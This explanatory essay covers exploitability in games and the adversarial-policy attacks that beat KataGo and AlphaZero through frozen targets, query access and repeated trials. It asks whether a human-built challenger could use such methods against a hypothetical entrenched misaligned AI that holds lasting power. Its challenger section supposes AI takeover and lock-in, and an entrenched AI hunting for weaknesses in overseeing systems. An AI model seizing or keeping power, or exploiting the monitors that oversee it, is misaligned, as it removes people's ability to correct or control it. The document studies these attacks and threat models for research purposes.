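# Frozen targets, query access and repeated trials: what game exploits needed, and whether a challenger to an entrenched AI would have it

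## What is an exploit, and what does it need?

In the study of games, an exploit is a way of winning that relies on a specific error of one opponent rather than on greater overall strength. The best-known recent example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of it. Computers have beaten the best humans at Go since 2016, when AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and the open-source program KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo was. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games, with KataGo running at settings that make it stronger than any human.

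The same program is a poor Go player. One member of the team, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team also let the public play it on a Go server for a month, and after about 2,300 games its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. So a program that loses to amateurs beats a program that beats professionals. Game theory has ordinary words for this, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain them.

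### Best responses and exploitability

A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation the game can produce. It may involve chance, as when a player rolls a die to choose between rock, paper and scissors. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side wins the other loses, so a single number describes each result. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win can count as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

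Suppose a player picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this can work out the average score of each reply.

| Reply | When the player picks rock (1/2) | When the player picks paper (1/4) | When the player picks scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Always paper | +1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
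| Always scissors | −1/2 | +1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |

Always playing paper earns the most. It is the best response, the strategy that does best against one given, fixed strategy.

The value of a game is the average result that a player can guarantee against an opponent who always finds the best response. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and a player secures it by choosing each option a third of the time. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) shows that no other mix guarantees this result, and that each choice should be independent of earlier rounds because a clever opponent can detect and use any regularity. When both players choose this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

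Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that safety. It is the amount a best response wins against the strategy, minus the fair value of the game. For the rock-heavy player, this is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4 of a point per round. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes this one-player definition as $\epsilon_1(\sigma_1) = b_2(\sigma_1) - v_2^*$, where $b_2$ is the opponent's best-response payoff and $v_2^*$ is the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Some papers average over both players instead. Under the convention in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), a rock-heavy player and a perfectly random one have an exploitability of 1/8 as a pair.

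The perfectly random player cannot lose on average, but also wins nothing from the rock-heavy player, because the rows of the table average to 0. A player has to abandon safe play to win the quarter point. Always playing paper wins it, but it is as exploitable as a strategy can be, because an opponent who always plays scissors beats it every round.

### How A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A

Those strategies form a circle. Always-paper beats the rock-heavy player by a quarter point a round, the rock-heavy player beats always-scissors by the same margin, and always-scissors beats always-paper every time. The Go puzzle has the same structure, with KataGo as the rock-heavy player, the program trained against it as always-paper, and the amateur as always-scissors. "Beats" is a relation between two strategies, and it need not rank all strategies from worst to best. Game theorists call it non-transitive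 when it runs in a circle.

There is some dispute about how common such cycles are in serious games. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, but these are weak, contrived strategies that a human would hardly ever play. They argue that as play improves, cycles shrink and skill matters more, so a picture of all the strategies in a game would resemble a spinning top, thick in the middle and narrow at the upper end. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in records of real games from two online chess servers by counting the three-way cycles that run through each strategy.

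On that picture, KataGo should sit near the tip, where cycles are small, yet Wang and colleagues found a very lopsided one. In the idealised version of the spinning top, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in the layers below it, so a cycle can only run inside one layer, and KataGo would have to share a layer with a beginner. The most likely explanation is that the chess records cover strategies that people use, whereas a training algorithm will take any strategy that wins, however bad it is otherwise. Czarnecki and colleagues partly anticipated this. They mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and suggest that cycles trouble algorithms far more than they trouble humans.

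### Exploit or strength?

The program under attack is the target (often called the "victim" in papers). An adversary is a program trained only to beat one particular target, not to play well in general.

An adversary that beats its target may have found an error, or it may simply have become the better player. To tell the difference, Wang and colleagues check for a circle in which the adversary beats the target, the target beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. They also track the computing power the adversary uses in training and in play, because otherwise one could train KataGo for longer than its makers did and call the result an attack.

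Some cases in ordinary competition fall in between. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post explaining the Go result, its author compares the attack to preparing for a match against the chess player Magnus Carlsen by searching his past games for a weak opening. One reply argues that quantity matters, since someone who questioned a simulated Carlsen millions of times and trained a program on the answers would have a doubtful claim to having beaten him personally. Both have a point. Preparation gradually becomes exploitation as the winning play is fitted more closely to one opponent.

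The gap between winning by strength and winning by exploit can be large. Timbers and colleagues trained a neural network to play Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, and matched it against CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium play. CFR+ won by 0.72 per game. A best response to the same network wins about 2.4 per game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than a best response wins against a player who moves at random. Judging the network only by its match against CFR+ would badly underestimate its weakness.

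A computer can calculate the best response exactly in Leduc poker, and can just about do so in one simplified form of full-size poker with roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has around $10^{170}$, so researchers can only train an adversary and see how well it does. Its result is a lower limit on the target's exploitability, so a failed attack proves little, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

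Exploitability is also a blunt measure when the only results are a win and a loss. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They propose looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for example how much training it takes. That is more useful for Go as well. Go is too complex for perfect play, so every Go program has weak spots, and a strategy that wins by using them exists whether or not anyone finds it. Programs differ in how hard that strategy is to find.

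### Four conditions

The Go attack enjoyed four advantages that kept this cost down:

1. A target that does not learn. KataGo's strategy stayed the same while the adversary trained against it, which makes it a frozen target. Once one side's strategy is fixed, the game turns into a problem for a single player, and standard training methods apply. A rock-heavy player who noticed the run of paper would switch to scissors.
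2. Access to the target's responses. The attacker could find out what KataGo would do in a position of the attacker's choosing. One such request is a query.
3. Many trials without penalty. The adversary could lose game after game and start again at no cost beyond the computing time.
4. A small, fixed set of legal moves. On a full-size board a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, or can pass. Neither side can do anything else, and the rules do not change during the game.

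Even a bias as simple as the rock-heavy player's takes many rounds to discover from play. A perfectly random player throws five or more rocks in ten rounds about one time in five, so five rocks in ten are weak evidence of a bias. Fifty rocks in a hundred rounds are strong evidence, because a random player would throw that many less than once in a thousand attempts. In Go, the attacker does not know in advance what sort of error to look for, and the number of possible errors is enormous.

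The conditions also support each other. In *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants wondered whether a human champion might have blind spots like KataGo's. One of them imagined a program that plays a particular Go professional, travels back in time, plays the same person again, and repeats this millions of times. The participant thought the professional might turn out to have a wrong idea about Go that reliably causes an oversight in a certain type of position, or might not. Time travel would give the program both a frozen target and unlimited trials. An attacker would have neither against a real professional, who remembers losing.

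### Three kinds of access

An attacker can have three levels of access to a target. With white-box access, the attacker can read the target's weights, the numbers inside its neural network that determine its behaviour, and use them to calculate which change of input would do the most damage. With gray-box access, the attacker can run the network on any input but cannot see the weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only what the target does in ordinary use, which in Go means the moves it plays in real games. Some authors call any attack made without access to the weights a black-box attack.

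Wang and colleagues had gray-box access, which meant they could set up any position, including one that would never arise in a sensible game, and see how likely KataGo was to play each move. When their adversary looked ahead, it could therefore use KataGo's own network to predict the replies instead of guessing them. Anyone who can run a copy of a program on their own machine has this kind of access, so it is a modest assumption for open-source or commercially available software.

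An attacker who cannot practise against the target can try transfer, which means finding an exploit on one system and using it against another. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a plain-language account of the same research, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) conclude that an attacker can mount a black-box attack on a system if they have gray-box access to a sufficiently similar one. How similar the two must be is a separate question, and it matters a good deal when the attacker cannot copy the real target.

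### The entrenched AI and the challenger

People outside computer Go took an interest in these results because of a hypothetical contest with much higher stakes, between an entrenched AI and a challenger. An entrenched AI is a misaligned AI system, one whose aims conflict with human aims, that already holds lasting power and acts to keep it. A challenger is a later AI, built by humans and pursuing human aims, that tries to displace it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) considers the wider question of whether advanced AI could keep one set of goals in power for a very long time. It discusses foreign intervention and internal rebellion, and has a separate chapter on how well such an order would withstand actors who do not share its goals. A challenger would be such an actor. It would presumably start with fewer resources than the entrenched AI, and perhaps less ability, and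 would lose a contest of strength.

If an adversary that loses to beginners can beat the strongest Go program available, a challenger might be able to beat an entrenched AI by finding a similar blind spot, without matching its overall strength. One participant in *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* expected that an early superintelligent AI would probably have several such weaknesses, and thought they could serve as a last line of defence. Another read the Go result as a sign that current methods of building AI lack something that human intelligence has, which would make dramatic takeovers less likely. A third gave the usual answer to that, which is that an AI could take over the world without being immune to white-box attacks, as long as it had some resistance to black-box ones.

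Gleave and colleagues warned, based on the same result, that AI systems people rely on, including those that supervise other AIs, may also have hidden weaknesses. A challenger built by humans could have them too, and an entrenched AI would have strong reason to look for them.

The forum discussion also produced the main reason for caution about the hopeful reading. One participant noted that people who lose to a trick remember it or hear about it, while a Go program keeps losing to the same trick until somebody retrains it. Another called it "heavily load bearing" that the adversary could train indefinitely against a near-perfect copy of its target. Both remarks were about human champions, whom nobody can copy or reset, but an entrenched AI might well be just as hard to copy or reset.

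## How were the superhuman Go programs beaten?

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest Go program that anyone could download, and it had trained against an opponent that was always trying to win, which should already have exposed its easy weaknesses. They built the adversary by adapting KataGo's own training method.

### How KataGo chooses a move

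KataGo consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. One is the policy, a probability for each possible move, which is higher for moves that look promising. The other is the value, an estimate of how likely the player is to win from that position. KataGo can play from the policy alone, without search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that even then it plays at the level of a weak professional.

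The search improves on the policy by looking ahead. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the version in KataGo, which he created. The technique, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, or playout, starts from the current position and follows the tree downwards, and at every position along the way it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

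$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions already examined after move $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability the policy gives to $c$, $N(c)$ is the number of playouts through $c$, and $N$ is the total number through all the moves at that point. When a playout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and the network evaluates it. After the last playout, KataGo usually plays the move that received the most playouts.

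Suppose the search has sent 90 playouts through move A, which the policy rates at 80%, and 10 through move B, which it rates at 10%. If their average values are 0.55 and 0.60, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.70, so the next playout goes to B. The search can correct the policy in this way when a move turns out better than it looked, but this takes much longer if the policy rates the move close to zero. KataGo values an untried move at the average for the position minus a penalty, and the penalty would be about 0.19 in this example. With Wu's settings, a move that the policy rates at one in a thousand would need roughly 30,000 playouts to overcome that penalty and be tried for the first time.

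KataGo learns by self-play, starting from random moves. It trains the policy to predict how the search divided its playouts, and the value to predict who won the game. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from. The network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Wu added these targets because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board decided the game, whereas an ownership map shows where the mistake was.

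This process teaches the network only about positions that come up when KataGo plays itself. Wu adds random noise to the policy during training and forces the search to spend some playouts on unlikely moves, which widens the range of positions somewhat. But positions that neither side has any reason to create will still be very rare in the data.

### The rules of the attack

In security research, a threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has gray-box access and faces a frozen target, since "the victim agent follows a fixed policy".

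During a game, the adversary can only make moves an ordinary player could make. Work by Lan and colleagues from the same period instead added two specially chosen moves to the board, which made KataGo play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who could choose an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

### Training the adversary

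The adversary began as a small network with random weights. It had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network it eventually beat, and took about a fiftieth as much compute to run. The threat model ruled out starting from a copy of KataGo's weights. The team also thought a random start would encourage the search for weaknesses, since a copy of KataGo might just become a slightly better Go player.

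The adversary then played against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed, and learned only from its own turns. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. If the adversary had also learned from KataGo's turns, it would have learned to imitate the program it was supposed to exploit.

The team also changed the search. In self-play, a program can use its own policy to predict its opponent's moves because both sides are the same program, but those predictions would be wrong for an adversary facing KataGo. So whenever the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it gave that position to KataGo's network and sampled a reply from the probabilities the network returned. On its own turns, it used the same kind of formula as KataGo. With 600 visits per move, the adversary could make hundreds of these queries before placing one stone.

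This standard version of the search models KataGo as playing straight from its policy, which underestimates KataGo when it searches. A more accurate version runs KataGo's complete search every time the adversary's tree reaches one of KataGo's turns, but the compute required grows in proportion to KataGo's visits and soon becomes impractical against a target with thousands of visits. The team used the standard version for nearly everything.

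An adversary that loses every game learns very little from the results. KataGo's additional training signals helped because even a lost game shows who owned each part of the board at the end. The team also used a curriculum, a series of opponents in order of difficulty. KataGo's developers publish the networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on to the next when its win rate passed a threshold.

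For the strongest adversary, the curriculum had 28 stages. The first opponent was a KataGo network of the same small size as the adversary. Ten stronger networks followed, ending with the strongest available, and all eleven played without search. The team then kept the last network and doubled its visits at each stage, from 2 to 131,072. The adversary advanced after winning half its games in the early stages and three quarters once KataGo was searching.

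### The pass attack

The first successful adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. A player who sees nothing left to gain can pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not save them if play went on, and remove them before counting. Computer programs need rules they can apply without such an agreement. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo was using, a player gets a point for each of their stones and for each empty point in a region that only their stones border. A stray enemy stone inside such a region stops its empty points from counting, unless the stones around the region could survive any number of enemy moves in a row.

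The adversary took one corner of the board and left the rest to KataGo, scattering a few weak stones there. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, explains that KataGo could easily have captured most of these stones. Instead, KataGo passed and the adversary passed too. The adversary won because its corner counted in full and KataGo's much larger area did not.

The adversary won 99.9% of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games examined more closely. After KataGo's last move in each game, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions were not inherently hard to judge.

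Wang and colleagues also wrote a crude program that played random legal moves around the outside of the board. Even this won 45% of its games as White when KataGo played without search, mostly because of the bonus points White receives for moving second. A little search was enough to stop the trained adversary. When KataGo had 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if it had enough compute to simulate KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% even with exact simulation.

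In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several readers doubted that this was an exploit. They argued that KataGo had passed where a sensible human would, and had lost only on a technicality of computer scoring. A member of the research team replied that KataGo had trained under the same rules, which were part of its network's input, and that it would not have won under any of the area-scoring rules it supports. Wang and colleagues add that they had switched off an optional setting that makes KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents.

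The most careful critic accepted that the network had made a mistake but did not think it mattered, because such positions hardly ever arise in normal games and a program with enough visits to consider what happens after two passes will avoid them. That seems right about the practical importance of the pass attack, but the 135-point misprediction was still an error under the rules KataGo was using.

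The team then blocked the trick with a hand-written rule that forbade KataGo from passing until it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 with 2,048 visits, so the patch barely affected KataGo's strength.

But the patch introduced a new weakness. Go sometimes produces a standoff in which whichever side moves first loses its stones, so both should leave it alone. A program that cannot pass may have to move there. Another adversary, which the team had started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

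### The cyclic attack

With passing blocked, the team repeated the whole training process against the patched KataGo, and the adversary found a much more serious weakness. In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. Filling the last liberty captures the whole group. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that loops round and joins up with itself, then surrounds the loop and captures it.

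The strongest version of this cyclic adversary always used 600 visits per move. The team tested it against KataGo with and without the rule against early passing, with the results below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
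| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

The results without the rule show that the adversary was not relying on an oddity introduced by the patch. The bottom two figures are less exact, because 50 games leave a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour to choose a move on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's level in these games is far above any human's in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes the best professionals at around 128 visits, and that at 512 it is more than 600 Elo points ahead of the top player. A 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Their estimates come from a chain of comparisons, starting with another program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The chain assumes that if one player beats a second, and the second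 beats a third, the first would also beat the third, which is not true of the adversary's results. But KataGo's lead is so large that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

Timbers and colleagues had independently used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero, the program on which KataGo's design is based. They won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that the copy's strength was somewhere between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly better than all of them, so the KataGo result was the first against a clearly superhuman program.

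The cyclic strategy developed gradually. The team's Go expert reviewed games from successive stages of training and found no consistent plan in the earliest ones. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly trapped large groups with few liberties by surrounding them with many small threats, but this hardly ever worked when KataGo used search. After about 270 million steps, it mostly used loops. It began to beat KataGo with search consistently only near the end of training, at around 500 million steps, by which time its traps took longer to close.

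That last change helps to explain why more search did not stop KataGo from losing. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, the expert found the last position from which it could still have won. Searching these positions again with 1,600 visits gave a wrong move every time, but 500,000 visits gave a correct move in eight of the ten. More search therefore helps, but the fully trained adversary's traps were deeper. In the games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also had KataGo search five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, this time with a billion visits each, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

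The adversary loses badly when its attack fails, because it gives up most of the board to set the attack up. The sample games on the project's *Cyclic attack* page include wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points against KataGo at 10 million visits, and losses by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

### One game, from start to finish

The project's *Game analysis* page goes through a typical game in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, played Black against an earlier version of the cyclic adversary.

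White's opening moves were poor. By move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and Kellin Pelrine, the expert commenting on the game, agreed that a strong human in its position would have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began building a small, square clump of stones in one quarter of the board. By any normal judgement these stones were dead. Elsewhere White played close to the edges, leaving the middle to Black.

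Black enclosed the clump of White stones. At move 74 White began using these apparently dead stones in a larger plan, and over more than a hundred moves it surrounded the Black stones in the top left. This left White stones in the centre, a ring of Black stones around them, and more White stones outside. KataGo, playing Black, was so strong in that part of the board that it often played elsewhere instead of answering White's moves there.

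Until move 189, Black could have saved its loop with one simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had been playing for a few months might have found it. KataGo played something else, and after White's next move no player could have saved the Black stones. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

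KataGo's estimated chance of winning can collapse and recover several times before it loses. *Game analysis* also reports the estimates from a second game, which KataGo lost by 140.5 points while playing with 4,096 visits. The estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, rose to 99% at move 268 and fell once more at move 272. Black captured White's group one move later. The players were fighting over a ko, a point where each side can keep recapturing a single stone, and KataGo's search probably found the coming capture on some turns and missed it on others.

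The adversary's own mistakes account for some of its losses. The expert examined ten games that it lost, and in all of them it had built the loop, or a loop with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the loop at once, or on its next turn, and didn't. Some of these errors came from its low-compute search, which treats KataGo as choosing moves without searching ahead. The search predicted that KataGo would leave the loop undefended, so the adversary put off the capture, and KataGo then defended. In the other six games KataGo broke out of the encirclement, mostly with moves that would have made sense for a player simply finishing off a won game.

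### Why KataGo misjudges loops

Wu has proposed an explanation, which Wang and colleagues report. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer evaluates a point mainly from the adjacent points, and information about a distant part of a group has to travel along the group one short step per layer. To estimate how safe a long group is, the network could pass a running count of liberties from stone to stone. If the group branches like a tree, the count is correct because every branch ends. In a loop, the count returns to its starting point with no record of which liberties it already includes. Wu hypothesizes that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and therefore rates the group as very safe. A loop with four liberties left, counted three times, would look like a group with twelve, which would be in little danger.

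Wang and colleagues tested part of this directly. They took positions with a loop and broke it with the smallest change possible, such as swapping the colour of one stone. The winning side, the groups' liberties and the best next move stayed the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. A few channels in the network's 26th layer also responded very differently to the two positions. Those channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair where the loop was already broken before the change.

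This is good evidence that the loop itself triggers the error. It is weaker evidence for double counting, because some other faulty way of evaluating loops would give the same results, and the team notes that the problem may not start in the 26th-layer channels. KataGo also already receives some liberty counts from a hand-written routine, added because Go networks sometimes fail to detect that a large group is about to be captured. The mistake is therefore more likely to lie in how the network evaluates a group's safety several moves ahead than in how it counts the empty points around the group now.

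Either way, such loops are rare in normal play, so self-play gave KataGo little training in handling them. The adversary produces them in almost every game. It has trouble fitting them in on smaller boards, and it wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

Go programs had other known weaknesses, and Wu had dealt with several of them by hand. One is the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early but neural networks handle surprisingly badly. KataGo has a separate routine that works out ladders and gives the result to the network. Such a fix is possible only if someone knows about the weakness. KataGo's developers have since added loop positions to its training, but the website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that new adversaries can still beat the retrained programs.

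### The adversary against beginners

Tony Wang, the team member who beat the cyclic adversary, also played the pass adversary. According to the project's *Human games* page, he won by 253.5 points with one colour and 314.5 with the other, on a board with only 361 points. His wins over the cyclic adversary were much closer.

These matches were slightly unfair to the adversaries, which still used KataGo's network to predict the moves of a human novice. The team thinks better predictions would have made little difference, because the adversaries also do badly against versions of KataGo that they did not train against. That is a reasonable guess, but the team did not test it. The answer matters little for deciding whether the adversaries won through an exploit, since a player whose success depends on predicting one opponent's moves is still relying on something specific to that opponent.

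### What the attackers had and what they lacked

The attack's formal conditions were gray-box access and a frozen target, but the team also had several other advantages because KataGo is open source.

The most important resource was probably the published history of KataGo's networks. Without it, a randomly initialised adversary would have had to start against an opponent that it almost never beat. The team could also raise the difficulty in small steps by setting KataGo's visits to any number. KataGo's source code let them reuse its training method, its network design and the extra inputs that Wu had added by hand. It also let them patch the target. They found the cyclic attack only because, when training kept leading back to the pass trick, they blocked that trick and started again.

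The researchers could play as many games as their computers allowed. The cyclic adversary used around a million games and about 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. A program scored each game, so the adversary always received a clear and correct result.

The attackers did not use KataGo's weights, although these are public. They proposed, but did not use, one method that would have needed the weights, in which a copy of KataGo's network learns to predict KataGo's moves against the adversary. They could not interfere with KataGo's moves or search during a game. Nor did they have more computing power in play, as KataGo at its strongest setting examined more than 16,000 positions for each one the adversary examined.

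The team also started without a particular weakness in mind. Some people in computer Go already knew that programs had trouble with loops, but the team learned of this only after training the cyclic adversary. Nobody had known that a player could produce the situation reliably enough to win with it. People had been using KataGo to practise and to analyse games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness.

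## How many practice games did exploits take?

The pass adversary trained on about 91,800 games and the cyclic adversary on about 1.01 million. KataGo had trained on about 56.6 million. Wang and colleagues also estimated the computing power each training run used, in days of work by a V100, a data-centre chip. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Program | Training games | V100-days | Share of KataGo's compute | V100-seconds per game |
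|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary | 91,800 | 20.4 | 0.13% | 19 |
| Cyclic adversary | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 14.0% | 190 |
| KataGo | 56.6 million | at least 15,881 | 100% | at least 24 |

The total for KataGo is a minimum. Its developers documented 6,730 V100-days for training on private hardware, and volunteers' computers did the rest. Wang and colleagues assumed that the volunteers' data took at least as much computing per position as the earlier data, so the adversaries' true shares are probably a little smaller. But their figures cover only the runs that produced the strongest adversaries, not the team's earlier experiments. The cyclic run took about 930 days of work on one of the newer chips the team used, or about a month on thirty of them.

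Weaker targets took less practice to beat, and some took none. Besides the script that played around the edge of the board, Wang and colleagues wrote one that played random legal moves anywhere. Both scripts won every game against a KataGo network that came from about a quarter of the way through training and played without search. They did much worse when the same network used 4 visits per move. The scripts also depended partly on earlier practice, because the team had modelled them on the behaviour of the trained adversary.

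### Why a few games cost so much

The cyclic adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo but used 14% as much compute, or about eight times as much per game. The difference comes from KataGo's search, which runs the network roughly once per visit. In the later part of its own training, KataGo used 1,500 visits for the moves it searched fully and 250 for the others. As the adversary's opponent in the last stage of its curriculum, KataGo used 131,072 visits for every move.

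Extra practice soon brought little improvement against a fixed level of search. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a version of the cyclic adversary trained with 4.7% as much compute as KataGo won 64.6% of its games. A version trained with 7.6% won 94%, and the final version, trained with 14%, won 95.7%. Nearly half of the adversary's training compute added less than two percentage points at this setting. The later training presumably helped more against deeper searches, since the adversary's practice opponents were using them by then.

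### Playing many games at once

If each game took an hour, playing the cyclic adversary's 1.01 million games one after another against a single copy of the target would take about 115 years. An attacker who could run 10,000 copies at the same time would finish in 101 hours, or a little over four days.

Playing the copies at the same time would be less useful than playing in sequence. The adversary learns from a game only after it ends, so with 10,000 hour-long games running together it would have only about a hundred rounds to improve. Shorter games would reduce that problem.

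### Queries during the search

The adversary's search queried KataGo's network far more often than KataGo played moves. The training settings allow a rough estimate of the number of queries.

The adversary trained on boards of several sizes, averaging about 265 points, compared with 361 on a full-size board. If a full-size game lasts about 300 moves, like the one described in the previous section, an average training game lasts about 220, and the adversary makes 110 of them. Suppose KataGo is to move in half of the 600 positions in each search, and each of those takes one query. The adversary then makes 33,000 queries per game and about 33 billion over the whole training run. KataGo played only about 110 million moves in those games.

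This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. For example, KataGo reuses stored evaluations, which its creator told the team usually saves 20% to 50% of the computation in a search. But even a tenth as many queries would be far too many for a target that responds slowly. At one query per second, 3.3 billion queries take about a century.

Under the same assumptions, the adversary's queries used most of the compute while KataGo played without search, but in the last stage KataGo's own search needed about 14 million evaluations per game, more than 400 times as many as the adversary's queries.

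### Free resets

A reset is free if losing a practice game uses only the attacker's computing time and the target neither remembers the game nor changes its play in response. KataGo's network never changed, so the adversary could lose any number of practice games.

Given the win rates that the curriculum required, it usually lost at least a quarter of its games until it reached the final opponent, so it probably lost a few hundred thousand games in total.

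Suppose instead that each loss had a one in 100,000 chance of making the target change its strategy. After 250,000 losses, there would be about an 8% chance that the target was still playing the old strategy. If the chance per loss were one in 10,000, that figure would fall to about one in 70 billion, so a small risk per game is enough to rule out this kind of training.

People who play Go bots on public servers can also start again after a loss, though their rating may drop. One reason Wang and colleagues give for caution about the rankings of humans and bots on such servers is that people can "adjust their strategies, while bots remain static". Yet apparently none of these players had used either exploit before the adversaries did. Most were playing to enjoy themselves or to improve, not to find a blind spot. A frozen target and the chance to start again were evidently not enough without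 many games or a deliberate search.

### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, whose attack on AlphaZero resembled the one on KataGo, trained their adversary for 100,000 learning steps, each using 2,048 example positions to adjust the network. AlphaZero's own training had taken 800,000 steps. Each experiment used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four to learn from them.

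The result depended heavily on how they organised the practice. They first trained the adversary directly against targets with 800 visits per move, and it won roughly 20% of its games against the standard copy of AlphaZero and 40% against a second copy whose value estimates were trained differently. They then used a curriculum that rose from 1 visit to 800 in seven stages, and the win rate reached around 90%. The 65% given in the previous section for 800 visits is Wang and colleagues' reading of the published curves. It is the safer figure to use and still a large improvement on the results without a curriculum. As in the KataGo attack, such a curriculum requires a target that the attacker can weaken at will.

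Timbers and colleagues also found that the stronger of two AlphaZero copies was easier to exploit. The second copy won about 77% of its games against the standard copy, but it lost to the adversary twice as often as the standard copy did.

Targets with the same exploitability can also differ in how much practice it takes to exploit them. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a player who always folds with a program that had run only seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. Their exploitability was almost the same, at 1 and 1.01. The second was still much harder for the adversary to exploit, as one would expect, because always folding is a very simple mistake.

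### Poker without practice games

An attacker who has the target's complete strategy may not need to practise. In small games, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates an exact best response without any sampled games, using linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best option under constraints. This isn't feasible in larger games, but a calculation that takes less computation can still be quite effective.

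In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested one in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards and bets over four rounds as five shared cards appear. "No-limit" means a player can bet any number of their remaining chips, so a single situation can offer thousands of legal actions. The game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points.

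Local best response tracks the probability that the target holds each of the 1,326 possible private hands. Whenever the target acts, the method multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the target would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a strong hand and a weak hand are equally likely, and the target always bets the strong one but bets the weak one only a quarter of the time. After a bet, the chance of a strong hand is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125), or 80%.

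For each bet it could make, the method then works out how likely the target is to fold and how likely the attacker is to win if the target calls, assuming nobody bets again. It plays the option with the highest expected gain. There is no training, so the method can win from the first hand.

However, it requires knowing what the target would do with every hand the target might hold. With 56 possible bets to consider, a single decision takes about 74,000 look-ups. An opponent at a real table reveals one action at a time, for one hidden hand.

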